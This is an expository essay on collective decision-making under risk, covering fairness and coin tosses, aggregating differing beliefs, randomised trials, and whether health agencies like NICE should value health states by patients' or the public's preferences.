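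Critics worry that this makes the axioms empty. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea could say that tea chosen over coffee is a different outcome from tea turned down for milk. If we accept every such distinction, no choices can violate the axioms, and we learn nothing from a theorem that relies on them. Broome answered that we should distinguish two outcomes only if their difference could justify preferring one to the other. Unfair treatment could justify such a preference, unlike the mere fact that milk was available.

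This is a reasonable place to draw the line, but we then need a view about what matters before we can tell whether a group satisfies the axioms. We also have to decide whether to count the unfairness if Ben doesn't mind how the warden chooses. Broome could count it, because he is concerned with what is good for people, but a sum of preferences would not include it.

Redescribing the outcomes also raises a technical difficulty, because the axioms require a ranking of every lottery over the outcomes, including one that yields "Ben loses a fair toss" for certain. No such option could exist, because a toss that Ben is certain to lose is not fair. Mongin and Pivato point out a similar obstacle in theorems about differing beliefs, because the proofs need a wide range of options.

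### A welfare function that favours the coin

Epstein and Segal drop independence for the group but keep it for each member. They also keep the strong Pareto condition, and add two conditions on the group's ranking:

- *Randomisation preference*: if the group is indifferent between x and y, but one member prefers x and another prefers y, then the group prefers a fair toss between them to either one.
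- *Mixture symmetry*: if the group is indifferent between x and y, then a one-third chance of x and a two-thirds chance of y is as good as the reverse. A group that preferred one of these lotteries would be siding with some of its members after judging that their claims balanced.

With a continuity condition, these imply that the group ranks options by a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities, which can include squares and products of two utilities but nothing more complicated. One version that treats everyone alike is

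(average expected utility)² − c × (variance of the expected utilities),

where c is positive and, for two people, at most 1. Suppose that the place is worth 2 and missing it is worth 1, and let c be 1/3. Naming Ana gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 2.25 − 0.08 = 2.17. The toss gives each person 1.5, so the variance is zero and the score is 2.25.

Since the formula uses expected utilities, whenever Ana and Ben agree on which of two options is better, it ranks them the same way. But it requires a common zero for their utilities as well as a common unit, while a sum requires only the common unit. Adding 10 to everyone's utility can change which option scores highest under the formula, but it never changes which has the highest sum.

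A familiar objection is that, by this reasoning, the warden should never stop tossing. If the coin picks Ana, the warden can either name her or toss again, and tossing still looks fairer. Epstein and Segal reply that Ana and Ben no longer have equal claims, because Ben has had his chance.

They show how a group could take this into account. Two people need a cure that is worth 10, and there is only one dose. The group also has two sums of money to distribute. One sum is worth 2 to whoever gets it, and both together are worth 3. The group wants to maximize the product of the two people's expected utilities, so its best plan is to toss a coin for the cure and give each person one sum. Each then expects 5 + 2 = 7, and the product is 49. After the toss, the winner has 12 and the loser 2, so the product is 24. Giving both sums to the loser would raise it to 10 × 3 = 30, so the group would want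 to break its promise to give the winner one sum.

The group can avoid this by adding to what each person gets what they would have had if the coin had landed the other way. Keeping to the plan then scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196, and changing it scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180.

Harsanyi's reply about the lottery of birth is harder to answer, because the group must decide which past chances to count. He asked whether Diamond's view would require us to reassign people's genes at random. Epstein and Segal say it would not, since genes have already been assigned by chance and a second lottery could make things worse. But if the army must draft either a green-eyed or a blue-eyed man, someone could say that their eye colours were also assigned by chance, so no coin toss is needed. Epstein and Segal leave open when the history of past chances should begin. This seems to be the weakest part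 of their theory, since it can recommend a coin toss only after we have decided that the lottery of birth wasn't enough.

### Equal chances or equal results?

A coin toss gives Ana and Ben equal prospects *ex ante* (before the toss) but unequal results *ex post* (after it). Suppose the warden has four options, and a single coin settles anything left to chance.

| | Heads: Ana, Ben | Tails: Ana, Ben | Equal ex ante? | Equal ex post? |
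|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Ana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | No | No |
| Toss for one place | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes | No |
| Toss to admit both or neither | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Half the night each | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | Yes |

All four options have an expected total of 1. Someone who cares only about equality ex ante will rank naming Ana last and the other three equally. Someone who cares only about equality ex post will see no advantage in tossing for one place over naming Ana. Mongin and Pivato describe a compromise that scores each option under several sets of weights and keeps the lowest score. In their example, the four options score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, which fits both intuitions, but it is unclear how to choose the weights.

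Equality of prospects can also conflict with equality of results. In an example from the legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one policy gives Ana 3 and Ben 1 for certain, while another uses a coin flip to decide which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The coin flip makes their prospects equal but their results more unequal. Adler and Sanchirico would choose the first policy because they think policymakers should focus on how equal the results are likely to be, rather than how equal people's prospects are.

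Their view can violate the Pareto condition. Suppose one policy gives Ana and Ben utilities of 81 and 9, another gives them 64 and 25, and under either policy a coin toss decides who gets the larger amount. Ana and Ben both prefer the first policy, which gives each an expected utility of 45 instead of 44.5. But someone who values equal results and scores each policy by adding the square roots of the final utilities gets 12 for the first and 13 for the second, so they would choose the second policy against both people's preferences.

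Manski observes that democracies usually insist on equal treatment ex post. Americans with the same income, deductions and exemptions owe the same federal income tax, and equal protection means living under the same laws, not having the same chance of living under different ones. Yet Americans accept random selection for tax audits, airport screening and jury service. They accepted a draft lottery during the Vietnam War and still accept a lottery for Green Cards, which let immigrants live in the United States. People seem to find chance acceptable when treating everyone alike would be impossible or wasteful, as it would be to put every citizen on the same jury.

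### Why toss a coin in a clinical trial?

Randomised trials give patients the same chance of receiving a treatment, though only some receive it. Medical ethics permits this only when doctors cannot tell in advance which treatment is better. Most scientists also think that good studies require randomisation, a view that is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory.

Mayo-Wilson explains why a single researcher who maximises expected utility never has to randomise, though they may do so among designs that tie for best. The expected utility of a random choice is a weighted average of the options' expected utilities, so it is never higher than that of the best option. If a bet on red is worth $54 to you and a bet on black $23, tossing a coin between them is worth $38.50. The same reasoning applies to choosing at random among ways to divide patients into groups.

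A group may have to if its members want different things. Mayo-Wilson treats everyone a study affects as a voter and each possible design as a candidate, though without proposing an actual vote. The group's rule assigns a probability to each design. *Anonymity* requires the probabilities to stay the same if voters swap preferences. *Neutrality* requires that if two designs swap places in every voter's ranking, their probabilities swap too. Together they imply that all the designs must be equally likely if two conditions hold:

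- *Equal representation*: each set of voters with identical preferences has the same number of members.
- *Diverse interests*: if we take any voter's ranking and rearrange the designs in it, some voter has the resulting ranking.

For example, 100 people with cancer join a trial that has room to treat only some of them. Each wants the new treatment, and none cares who else gets it. Mayo-Wilson concludes that the researchers must choose the treatment group at random.

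The conclusion is right, but the second condition is too strict for the example. With four patients and two places, the first patient likes the pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4. Exchanging 1–4 and 2–3 in that ranking gives a preference for 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, which no patient has. The argument only needs us to exchange patients, not pairs, since exchanging patients 1 and 2 turns the first patient's preferences into the second's.

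Mayo-Wilson finds neither anonymity nor neutrality plausible as a general rule for designing experiments. Neutrality is much too strong in the physical sciences, where experiments have no sentient subjects. Mayo-Wilson hopes that weaker principles will serve a similar purpose. Researchers' own preferences are probably not diverse enough to justify the usual designs either, though perhaps a design should also satisfy reasonable researchers who do not yet exist. If even their preferences would not be diverse enough, Mayo-Wilson faults the usual advice to randomise, because it would require researchers either to randomise among designs that everyone thinks equally good, which is harmless but optional, or to risk using a design that nobody prefers.

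The argument works well for the cancer patients, who have competing claims like Ana's and Ben's. If the patients stand to gain equally, every treatment group of the same size has the same total, so Harsanyi's sum would again allow a random choice without requiring it. But the argument does much less to explain why an agricultural scientist should randomise plots of wheat. If randomisation is necessary there, the reason is more likely to be evidence than fairness.

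### When people disagree about the facts

So far, everyone in the group has accepted the same probabilities. When they disagree, a natural method is to average their probabilities, separately average their utilities, and use the results to calculate expected utility for the group. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that this method conflicts with the Pareto condition unless the group ignores everyone but a dictator.

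Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995 using Savage's theory, in which people have their own probabilities. Suppose two people and the group they form all satisfy Savage's axioms, the Pareto condition holds, and the two people agree about at least one pair of options. If their utilities differ, their probabilities must be identical.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, show the problem with a duel. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight at dawn, but either can back down. For each, winning is worth 1, no duel is worth 0 and losing, which is fatal, is worth −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each gives the duel an expected utility of

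0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10,

and prefers it to no duel. The Pareto condition therefore requires the group to prefer it too. But whoever wins, the two utilities add up to 1 − 5 = −4. With equal weights, the duel is worth −4 to the group whatever probabilities it uses.

We could instead add up the men's own expected utilities, which gives 0.20 in favour of the duel. But this total relies on two incompatible forecasts. We use an 85% chance that the first man wins to calculate his gain, but only a 15% chance of the same outcome to calculate the second man's loss.

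Giving up independence, as Epstein and Segal do, doesn't remove the conflict. Mongin and Pivato report that it remains under a much weaker rule, by which one option is better than another if its result is better whatever happens. In the duel example, the group would break this rule because it would have to prefer the duel, although both possible results are worse than no duel.

The better solution is to weaken the Pareto condition. Mongin called agreements like the duellists' *spurious unanimity*, because a disagreement about values happens to cancel out a disagreement about facts. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives another example. Some voters support an amendment, others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Everyone therefore welcomes a two-thirds majority rule, although at least one side must be wrong about how many voters agree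 with it.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply the Pareto condition only to options whose possible results have probabilities that everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of their probabilities. The condition no longer covers the duel, since the men disagree about who will win. The three economists conclude only that the men's agreement does not justify the duel, not that society should stop it. One could still allow the duel out of respect for the men's freedom, without thinking it is a good idea.

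### Agreeing on a probability for different reasons

The restricted condition still has a flaw. Suppose that one of the valley's three flood pumps is broken. Ana and Ben both start out thinking there is a 49% chance it is the first, a 2% chance it is the second and a 49% chance it is the third. Ana then checks the third pump and Ben checks the first, and both pumps work. Neither knows what the other found, so each is now about 96% sure that the second pump is fine. A van can carry either parts for the first and third pumps or parts for the second, and both people prefer the first load. Since they also agree on these probabilities, the restricted condition requires the group to send that load. But their findings together show that the second pump is the broken one.

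Mongin and Pivato use an example with these numbers to argue against the restricted condition. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to combine their private information. This suggests that the group should treat its members' probabilities as evidence and ask what they are based on before averaging them.

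In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) justify treating beliefs and tastes differently on the grounds that only beliefs can be mistaken. They would respect a unanimous preference only if a single set of probabilities could justify it for everyone. This rule excludes the duel, because the first man favors it only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second favors it only if the first man's chance is below 1/6. The rule doesn't exclude the mistake about the pumps, because Ana's and Ben's original probabilities would justify it for both.

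*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) considers groups whose preferences are less precise. It finds that even a group with flexibility in how it takes account of people's beliefs has difficulty satisfying the full Pareto condition without ignoring someone.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, return to known probabilities but drop completeness. People can be unsure of their own tastes, so each person has a set of possible utility functions and ranks x at least as good as y only if x's expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. If the functions disagree, the person reserves judgement. If Ana prefers x to y and Ben can't decide, the usual Pareto condition doesn't apply. But neither of them ranks y at least as good as x, and Kurata and Nakamura require that the group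 not do so either.

They prove that the group must then have, for every combination of its members' possible utility functions, a utility function that is a weighted sum of the functions in that combination. The proof assumes that everyone is sure about at least one pair of outcomes and ranks it the same way. Suppose Ana doesn't know whether her loss from a false alarm is 1 or 3. With Ben's losses as before and equal weights, the group's threshold for the siren is 0.25 if her loss is 1 and about 0.32 if it is 3. At a forecast of 0.28, the group has to reserve judgement and can't pick the figure for Ana that makes its decision easier.

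The same condition fails when people are unsure of the probabilities, as Kurata and Nakamura found in a companion paper, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025). In the duel, this can happen even if both men have the same doubts. Suppose they both think the first man's chance of winning could be anything from 10% to 90%. Neither is sure that calling off the duel is at least as good as fighting, because each might have a 90% chance of winning. The condition would then forbid the group to judge calling it off at least as good, although the men's total utility is −4 if they fight. The companion paper therefore limits the condition to people with common tastes.

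### Does a group have preferences at all?

In a 1954 response to Arrow's theorem, the economist James Buchanan argued that only individuals have aims and values. He thought that calling a group rational or irrational treats it as a being that exists apart from its members, and he saw no reason to believe in such a being. He also didn't regard voting cycles as a defect, because if majorities keep changing, no majority can impose its choice permanently, and the losers can hope to win next time.

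If Buchanan is right, we have no reason to expect the valley's decisions to satisfy axioms designed for Ana. But his doubt has less force against Harsanyi than against someone who believes the valley itself has preferences, because Harsanyi's social ranking belongs to an individual making a moral judgement, and individuals do have preferences. Harsanyi still has to explain why this individual should satisfy independence when choosing for others, since Machina's mother apparently does not.

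Inconsistent decisions can also waste money. Ana's, Ben's and Eva's votes on the flood shelter formed a cycle, so if the shelter starts in the school and they vote on one move at a time, they could pay for three moves and end up back in the school. They all have a reason to want a rule that prevents this, even if the valley has no preferences of its own. But this reason doesn't support every axiom, because a warden who tosses a coin for the last bed and sticks to the result violates independence without wasting anyone's money.

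Buchanan's view would also change the answer to Spencer. On that view, a group has no preferences for a public loss function to represent. The function would be a rule for making decisions, and its defenders would have to show why Ana and Ben should each accept it.

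## Patients or the public: whose preferences health agencies use

Health agencies have had to answer Spencer's question in writing. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges which treatments are worth their price to the National Health Service. It has to compare drugs that prolong life with drugs that relieve pain, so it needs a number for how bad each illness is. It could get that number from people who have the illness or from the public, who pay for the treatment.

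### A number between death and full health

Agencies measure benefits in *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY and death counts as 0. If a year with an illness counts as 0.6, a drug that restores someone to full health for five years adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 QALYs. A treatment's cost per QALY is its extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it provides. NICE (2026) has raised its usual limit to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY.

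Patients describe their health in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five possible answers for each, which makes 5<sup>5</sup> = 3,125 possible states. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), a formula called a *value set* then turns each state into a number for how bad it is, based on interviews with the public and not on the judgment of the patients who filled in the questionnaire.

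Interviewers have two main ways of getting a number from someone's preferences:

- *Time trade-off*: Ana says that ten years with severe arthritis would be exactly as good as seven years in full health. The arthritis gets a value of 7 / 10 = 0.70.
- *Standard gamble*: Ana imagines an operation that would either cure her arthritis or kill her, and says she would accept a risk of death of up to 15%. The arthritis gets a value of 0.85, the chance of a cure at which she is indifferent.

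Ana's utilities for floods and false alarms came from the standard gamble. Time trade-off involves no risk, but it assumes that every year of life matters equally. If Ana cares less about distant years, she will give them up more readily, and her arthritis will look worse than she thinks it is. The standard gamble will make her arthritis look milder than she thinks it is if she is especially cautious about risking her life. Both methods can produce values below zero for states that people consider worse than death.

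Normalising death to 0 and full health to 1 for everyone makes a healthy year count the same for someone who loves life and for someone who is indifferent to it. NICE also explicitly weights QALYs by severity, multiplying those from treatments for severe enough illnesses by 1.2 or 1.7.

### Two treatments that change places

Suppose that an illness makes walking difficult, and that the public values life with it at 0.5 while patients value it at 0.8. One drug gives each patient two more years with the illness. Another cures the illness for four years but doesn't prolong life. Each costs £40,000 per patient. (All these figures are invented.)

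| | QALYs, public's values | Cost per QALY | QALYs, patients' values | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more years of life | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | £40,000 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | £25,000 |
| Four years without the illness | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | £20,000 | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | £50,000 |

Only the cure comes within NICE's limit if the agency uses the public's values, and only the life-extending drug does if it uses the patients' values. The ranking changes when the illness has a value of 2/3, so the agency needs to decide whether the value is above or below 2/3 but doesn't need an exact figure.

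Using patients' values doesn't always favour patients. The better patients say their lives are, the more an agency should pay to prolong those lives and the less it should pay to cure the illness. Using the public's values has the opposite drawback, because a year of a disabled person's life then counts for less than that person thinks it is worth.

If an agency used whichever value favored each treatment more, it would count an extra year with the illness as 0.8 and curing the illness during that year as another 0.5. The total of 1.3 is more than a year in full health can be worth.

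### How far apart are patients and the public?

Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, includes a meta-analysis that she and Anne Stiggelbout had published in 2010. They combined 30 studies in which both patients and other people valued health states. The other people were mostly members of the public, but some were health professionals or relatives. Patients gave higher values on average, by 0.20 of a standard deviation, which is a small difference. On the scale from death to full health, it depended on the method:

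| Method | Comparisons | Patients' average minus the others' |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 24 | 0.01 (not statistically significant) |
| Rating on a scale, with no trade-off | 22 | 0.04 |
| Time trade-off | 25 | 0.05 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing a description | 22 | 0.02 |
| Time trade-off, patients valuing their own health | 3 | 0.24 |

Peeters and Stiggelbout suspect that the standard gamble hides the difference because people dislike risking death so much that everyone gives values near the top of the scale.

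The last two rows suggest that what people are asked to value matters more than who they are. Patients and the public nearly agree when they read the same description of an illness. The large gap appears when patients value their own lives, but it rests on only three comparisons. Across all the methods, the gap between patients and the public was 0.67 standard deviations when patients valued their own health and 0.14 when they valued a description. These contrasts were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and Peeters and Stiggelbout called for further research to confirm them.

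This pattern fits the argument in Dolan's *Whose preferences count?* (1999) that the choice between patients and the public is a false dichotomy that doesn't help us understand the evidence. A patient with asthma who reads a description of blindness is guessing what blindness is like, as anyone else would be. A sample of the public also includes people who are ill.

An earlier meta-analysis found no significant differences between the preferences of patients and those of the general population (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences*). Peeters and Stiggelbout had ten newer studies, and also thought the earlier analysis might have erred by counting several results from the same study.

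The gap varies between illnesses, and patients sometimes give lower values than the public. In later interviews, 157 people with heart disease, 169 with cancer and 169 members of the public valued ten EQ-5D states by time trade-off. The heart patients' values averaged 0.11 lower than the public's, and the cancer patients' averaged 0.06 lower, though the cancer difference could have been due to chance. Most of these differences were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the groups' social and demographic characteristics. Peeters and Stiggelbout also found a smaller gap when the description named the illness, but only three of their comparisons left the name out. They excluded mental illness, so their averages don't cover depression.

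Jonker, Attema and colleagues (2016), in *Are Health State Valuations from the General Public Biased?*, found that, within a sample of the public, people whose own health was at least as bad as the problem they were valuing took off about 30% less for it. If a healthy person took off 0.10 for some difficulty in walking, someone who had that difficulty would take off about 0.07. Jonker and colleagues concluded that having few very ill people in a sample doesn't seem to bias the resulting value set. This is reassuring about the sampling, but it doesn't show that the healthy majority is right about what illness is like.

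Even a gap of 0.05 between the public's and patients' values can matter when an illness is mild. If the public values a year with the illness at 0.80 and patients value it at 0.85, a year's cure gains 0.20 QALYs by the public's values and 0.15 by the patients'. The cost per QALY is therefore a third higher with the patients' values.

### The case for asking the public

One argument for using the public's preferences is that the public pays. This draws on the first view, with taxpayers as the people on whose behalf the agency decides. Paying is a good reason to let the public settle how much to spend on health and whether severe illnesses deserve extra weight. It is a weaker reason to use the public's estimate of what an illness is like, since patients know that from experience.

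Another argument for using the public's preferences is that anyone may fall ill, so the public should choose as people do when they buy insurance. This resembles the third view in a practical form. But members of the public know their age and present health, so they are not choosing from behind a veil of ignorance. Harsanyi's observer, unlike Vickrey's, would also take on a patient's tastes when imagining being that patient, and so would use the patient's value for the illness instead of the public's.

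The public also has less at stake in any particular illness, which is what makes the second view's disinterested judge appealing. Patients who hoped for a cure could make it look more valuable by rating their health as worse than it is. There is little sign of this, since patients on average rate health states higher than the public does, although patients who wanted a life-extending drug would have an incentive to rate their health as better than it is.

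The remaining argument is that patients adapt. People with disabilities often report a better quality of life than others expect, which some researchers call the "disability paradox". Brazier (2005), in *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, discusses a paper by the philosopher Paul Menzel and colleagues on which kinds of adaptation should count. A man who loses the use of his legs may become skilled with a wheelchair and take up work he enjoys. He may also expect less from life, or forget how good it was to walk. If the service uses his present values, both kinds of adaptation reduce the benefit of a cure by the same amount.

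It seems right to count the new skills and new work, because they have made his life better. Counting lowered expectations is more doubtful, for the same reason as counting Eva's acceptance of her ground-floor flat. But the public's values are a crude remedy, because they tend to leave out both kinds of adaptation. It would be better to find out how much each contributes.

### The case for asking patients

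Patients know what their illness is like, while healthy people have to imagine it. Healthy people may focus on what they would lose and overlook how much they would get used to. On this argument, the public's answers are uninformed preferences, like the dehydrated traveller's wish for milk, and Railton would want them corrected before use.

Patients also have to live with the results. If that is why a person's preferences should count, patients have a better claim than the public to have theirs used.

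The fourth view, the weighted sum, seems to favour patients more clearly. If Eva is ill, the sum should contain Eva's utility for her own health. Ana's answer in an interview shows how bad the illness would be for Ana, not for Eva. Ana's interests still belong in the sum, but they enter through the taxes she pays and her own risk of falling ill. It is reasonable to replace Eva's answer with the public's average only if that average is a good estimate of hers, or if we have a reason to discount her answer.

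### What more evidence could settle

Whether healthy people mispredict the effects of illness is a factual question. Researchers can ask them how an illness would affect their work, friendships and enjoyment, and compare their predictions with what patients report. A better method is to follow healthy people over time and compare the predictions of those who fall ill with their own later reports.

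One result suggests that ignorance does not fully explain the gap between patients' ratings and the public's. Dylan Smith and colleagues expected people who had finished treatment to rate their former state much as current patients did, since both groups knew it from experience. Instead, their ratings were closer to the public's. They may have forgotten how well they coped. Or people may judge a state differently once they are no longer in it, even if they know it well, in which case giving the public better information will not close the gap.

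*Should patients have a greater role in valuing health states?* argues that the choice of whose values to use is ultimately normative, but should be informed by evidence about why patients' values differ from the public's. It also argues for telling members of the public more about patients' lives, including how patients adapt, before asking for their values. This is probably the best practical compromise, because it corrects the public's mistakes while leaving the decision with the people who pay.

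But people who had learned all this might still value the illness at 0.5, while patients valued it at 0.8. Researchers could find out how much of the patients' 0.8 came from new skills and how much from lowered expectations, but that would not settle whether lowered expectations should count, or whether paying for a health service entitles people to a say in how bad other people's illnesses are judged to be.

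### What agencies require

In 1996, a US expert panel recommended that decisions about allocating resources use the general public's preferences. A second panel mostly kept this advice. Sanders, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations for conduct, methodological practices, and reporting of cost-effectiveness analyses*, call "community preferences" the most appropriate for the standard analysis. However, they say patients' preferences are better in some situations, and that analysts who use the public's values for an illness should also show how the results change when they use the values of people who have it.

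NICE requires health states to be valued by a representative sample of the UK public, who must make choices rather than just give ratings. Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency has instead preferred values from people who are in the health state being valued. Agencies with similar aims and access to the same research have thus disagreed, as we would expect if the research can't settle the question.

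Versteegh and Brouwer (2016), in *Patient and general public preferences for health states*, suggest that guidelines could require results based on both patient and public values. When both sets of values favour the same treatment, as they often will if the gap is small, the agency doesn't have to choose between them. In the invented example above, reporting both results would show the agency that its choice of drug depended on whose values it used, but it would still have to choose.

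An agency that decides to ask the public must also decide which public to ask. Until 2026, NICE relied on interviews from 1993. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues produced a replacement from time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults (*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). In the new set, anxiety, depression and difficulty with usual activities have a greater relative effect on the values. NICE confirmed on 27 August that it would adopt the new set (Lamb, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, 2026).

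The change has much the same effect as moving from the public's values to the patients' in the example. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, recalculated 39 of NICE's past decisions. The new values are nearly always higher, especially for bad states, so extra years of life are worth more and improvements in health are usually worth less. NICE summarises the results like this:

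| Type of drug | Decisions | Median change in QALYs gained | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other illnesses, prolongs life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
| Other illnesses, doesn't prolong life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

We can't conclude that the British have simply changed their minds about illness since 1993, because the interview methods and the statistics changed too. For example, the old formula subtracted an extra 0.269 for any state that included an extreme problem, so a drug that relieved a patient's only extreme problem also got credit for removing that large deduction.

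NICE says that the new values give a more accurate picture of what matters to people today. That is a good reason to prefer them to the old ones if agencies should use the public's preferences, but it is not evidence that they should. NICE recognises that people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy or ulcerative colitis could lose out. Their illnesses and drugs have not changed, but other people have given different answers about how bad such health states would be.

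NICE doesn't expect much effect on patients' access to drugs that improve health without prolonging life. Most such drugs in the sample added very few QALYs, so a small price cut could greatly reduce the cost per QALY. Lamb, writing for the pharmaceutical industry's trade association, is less confident. The association's study of 71 appraisals found that patients could lose access to some drugs or get only restricted access. Its members have an interest in higher prices, but they also set those prices, so patients' access will depend partly on whether they agree to lower them.
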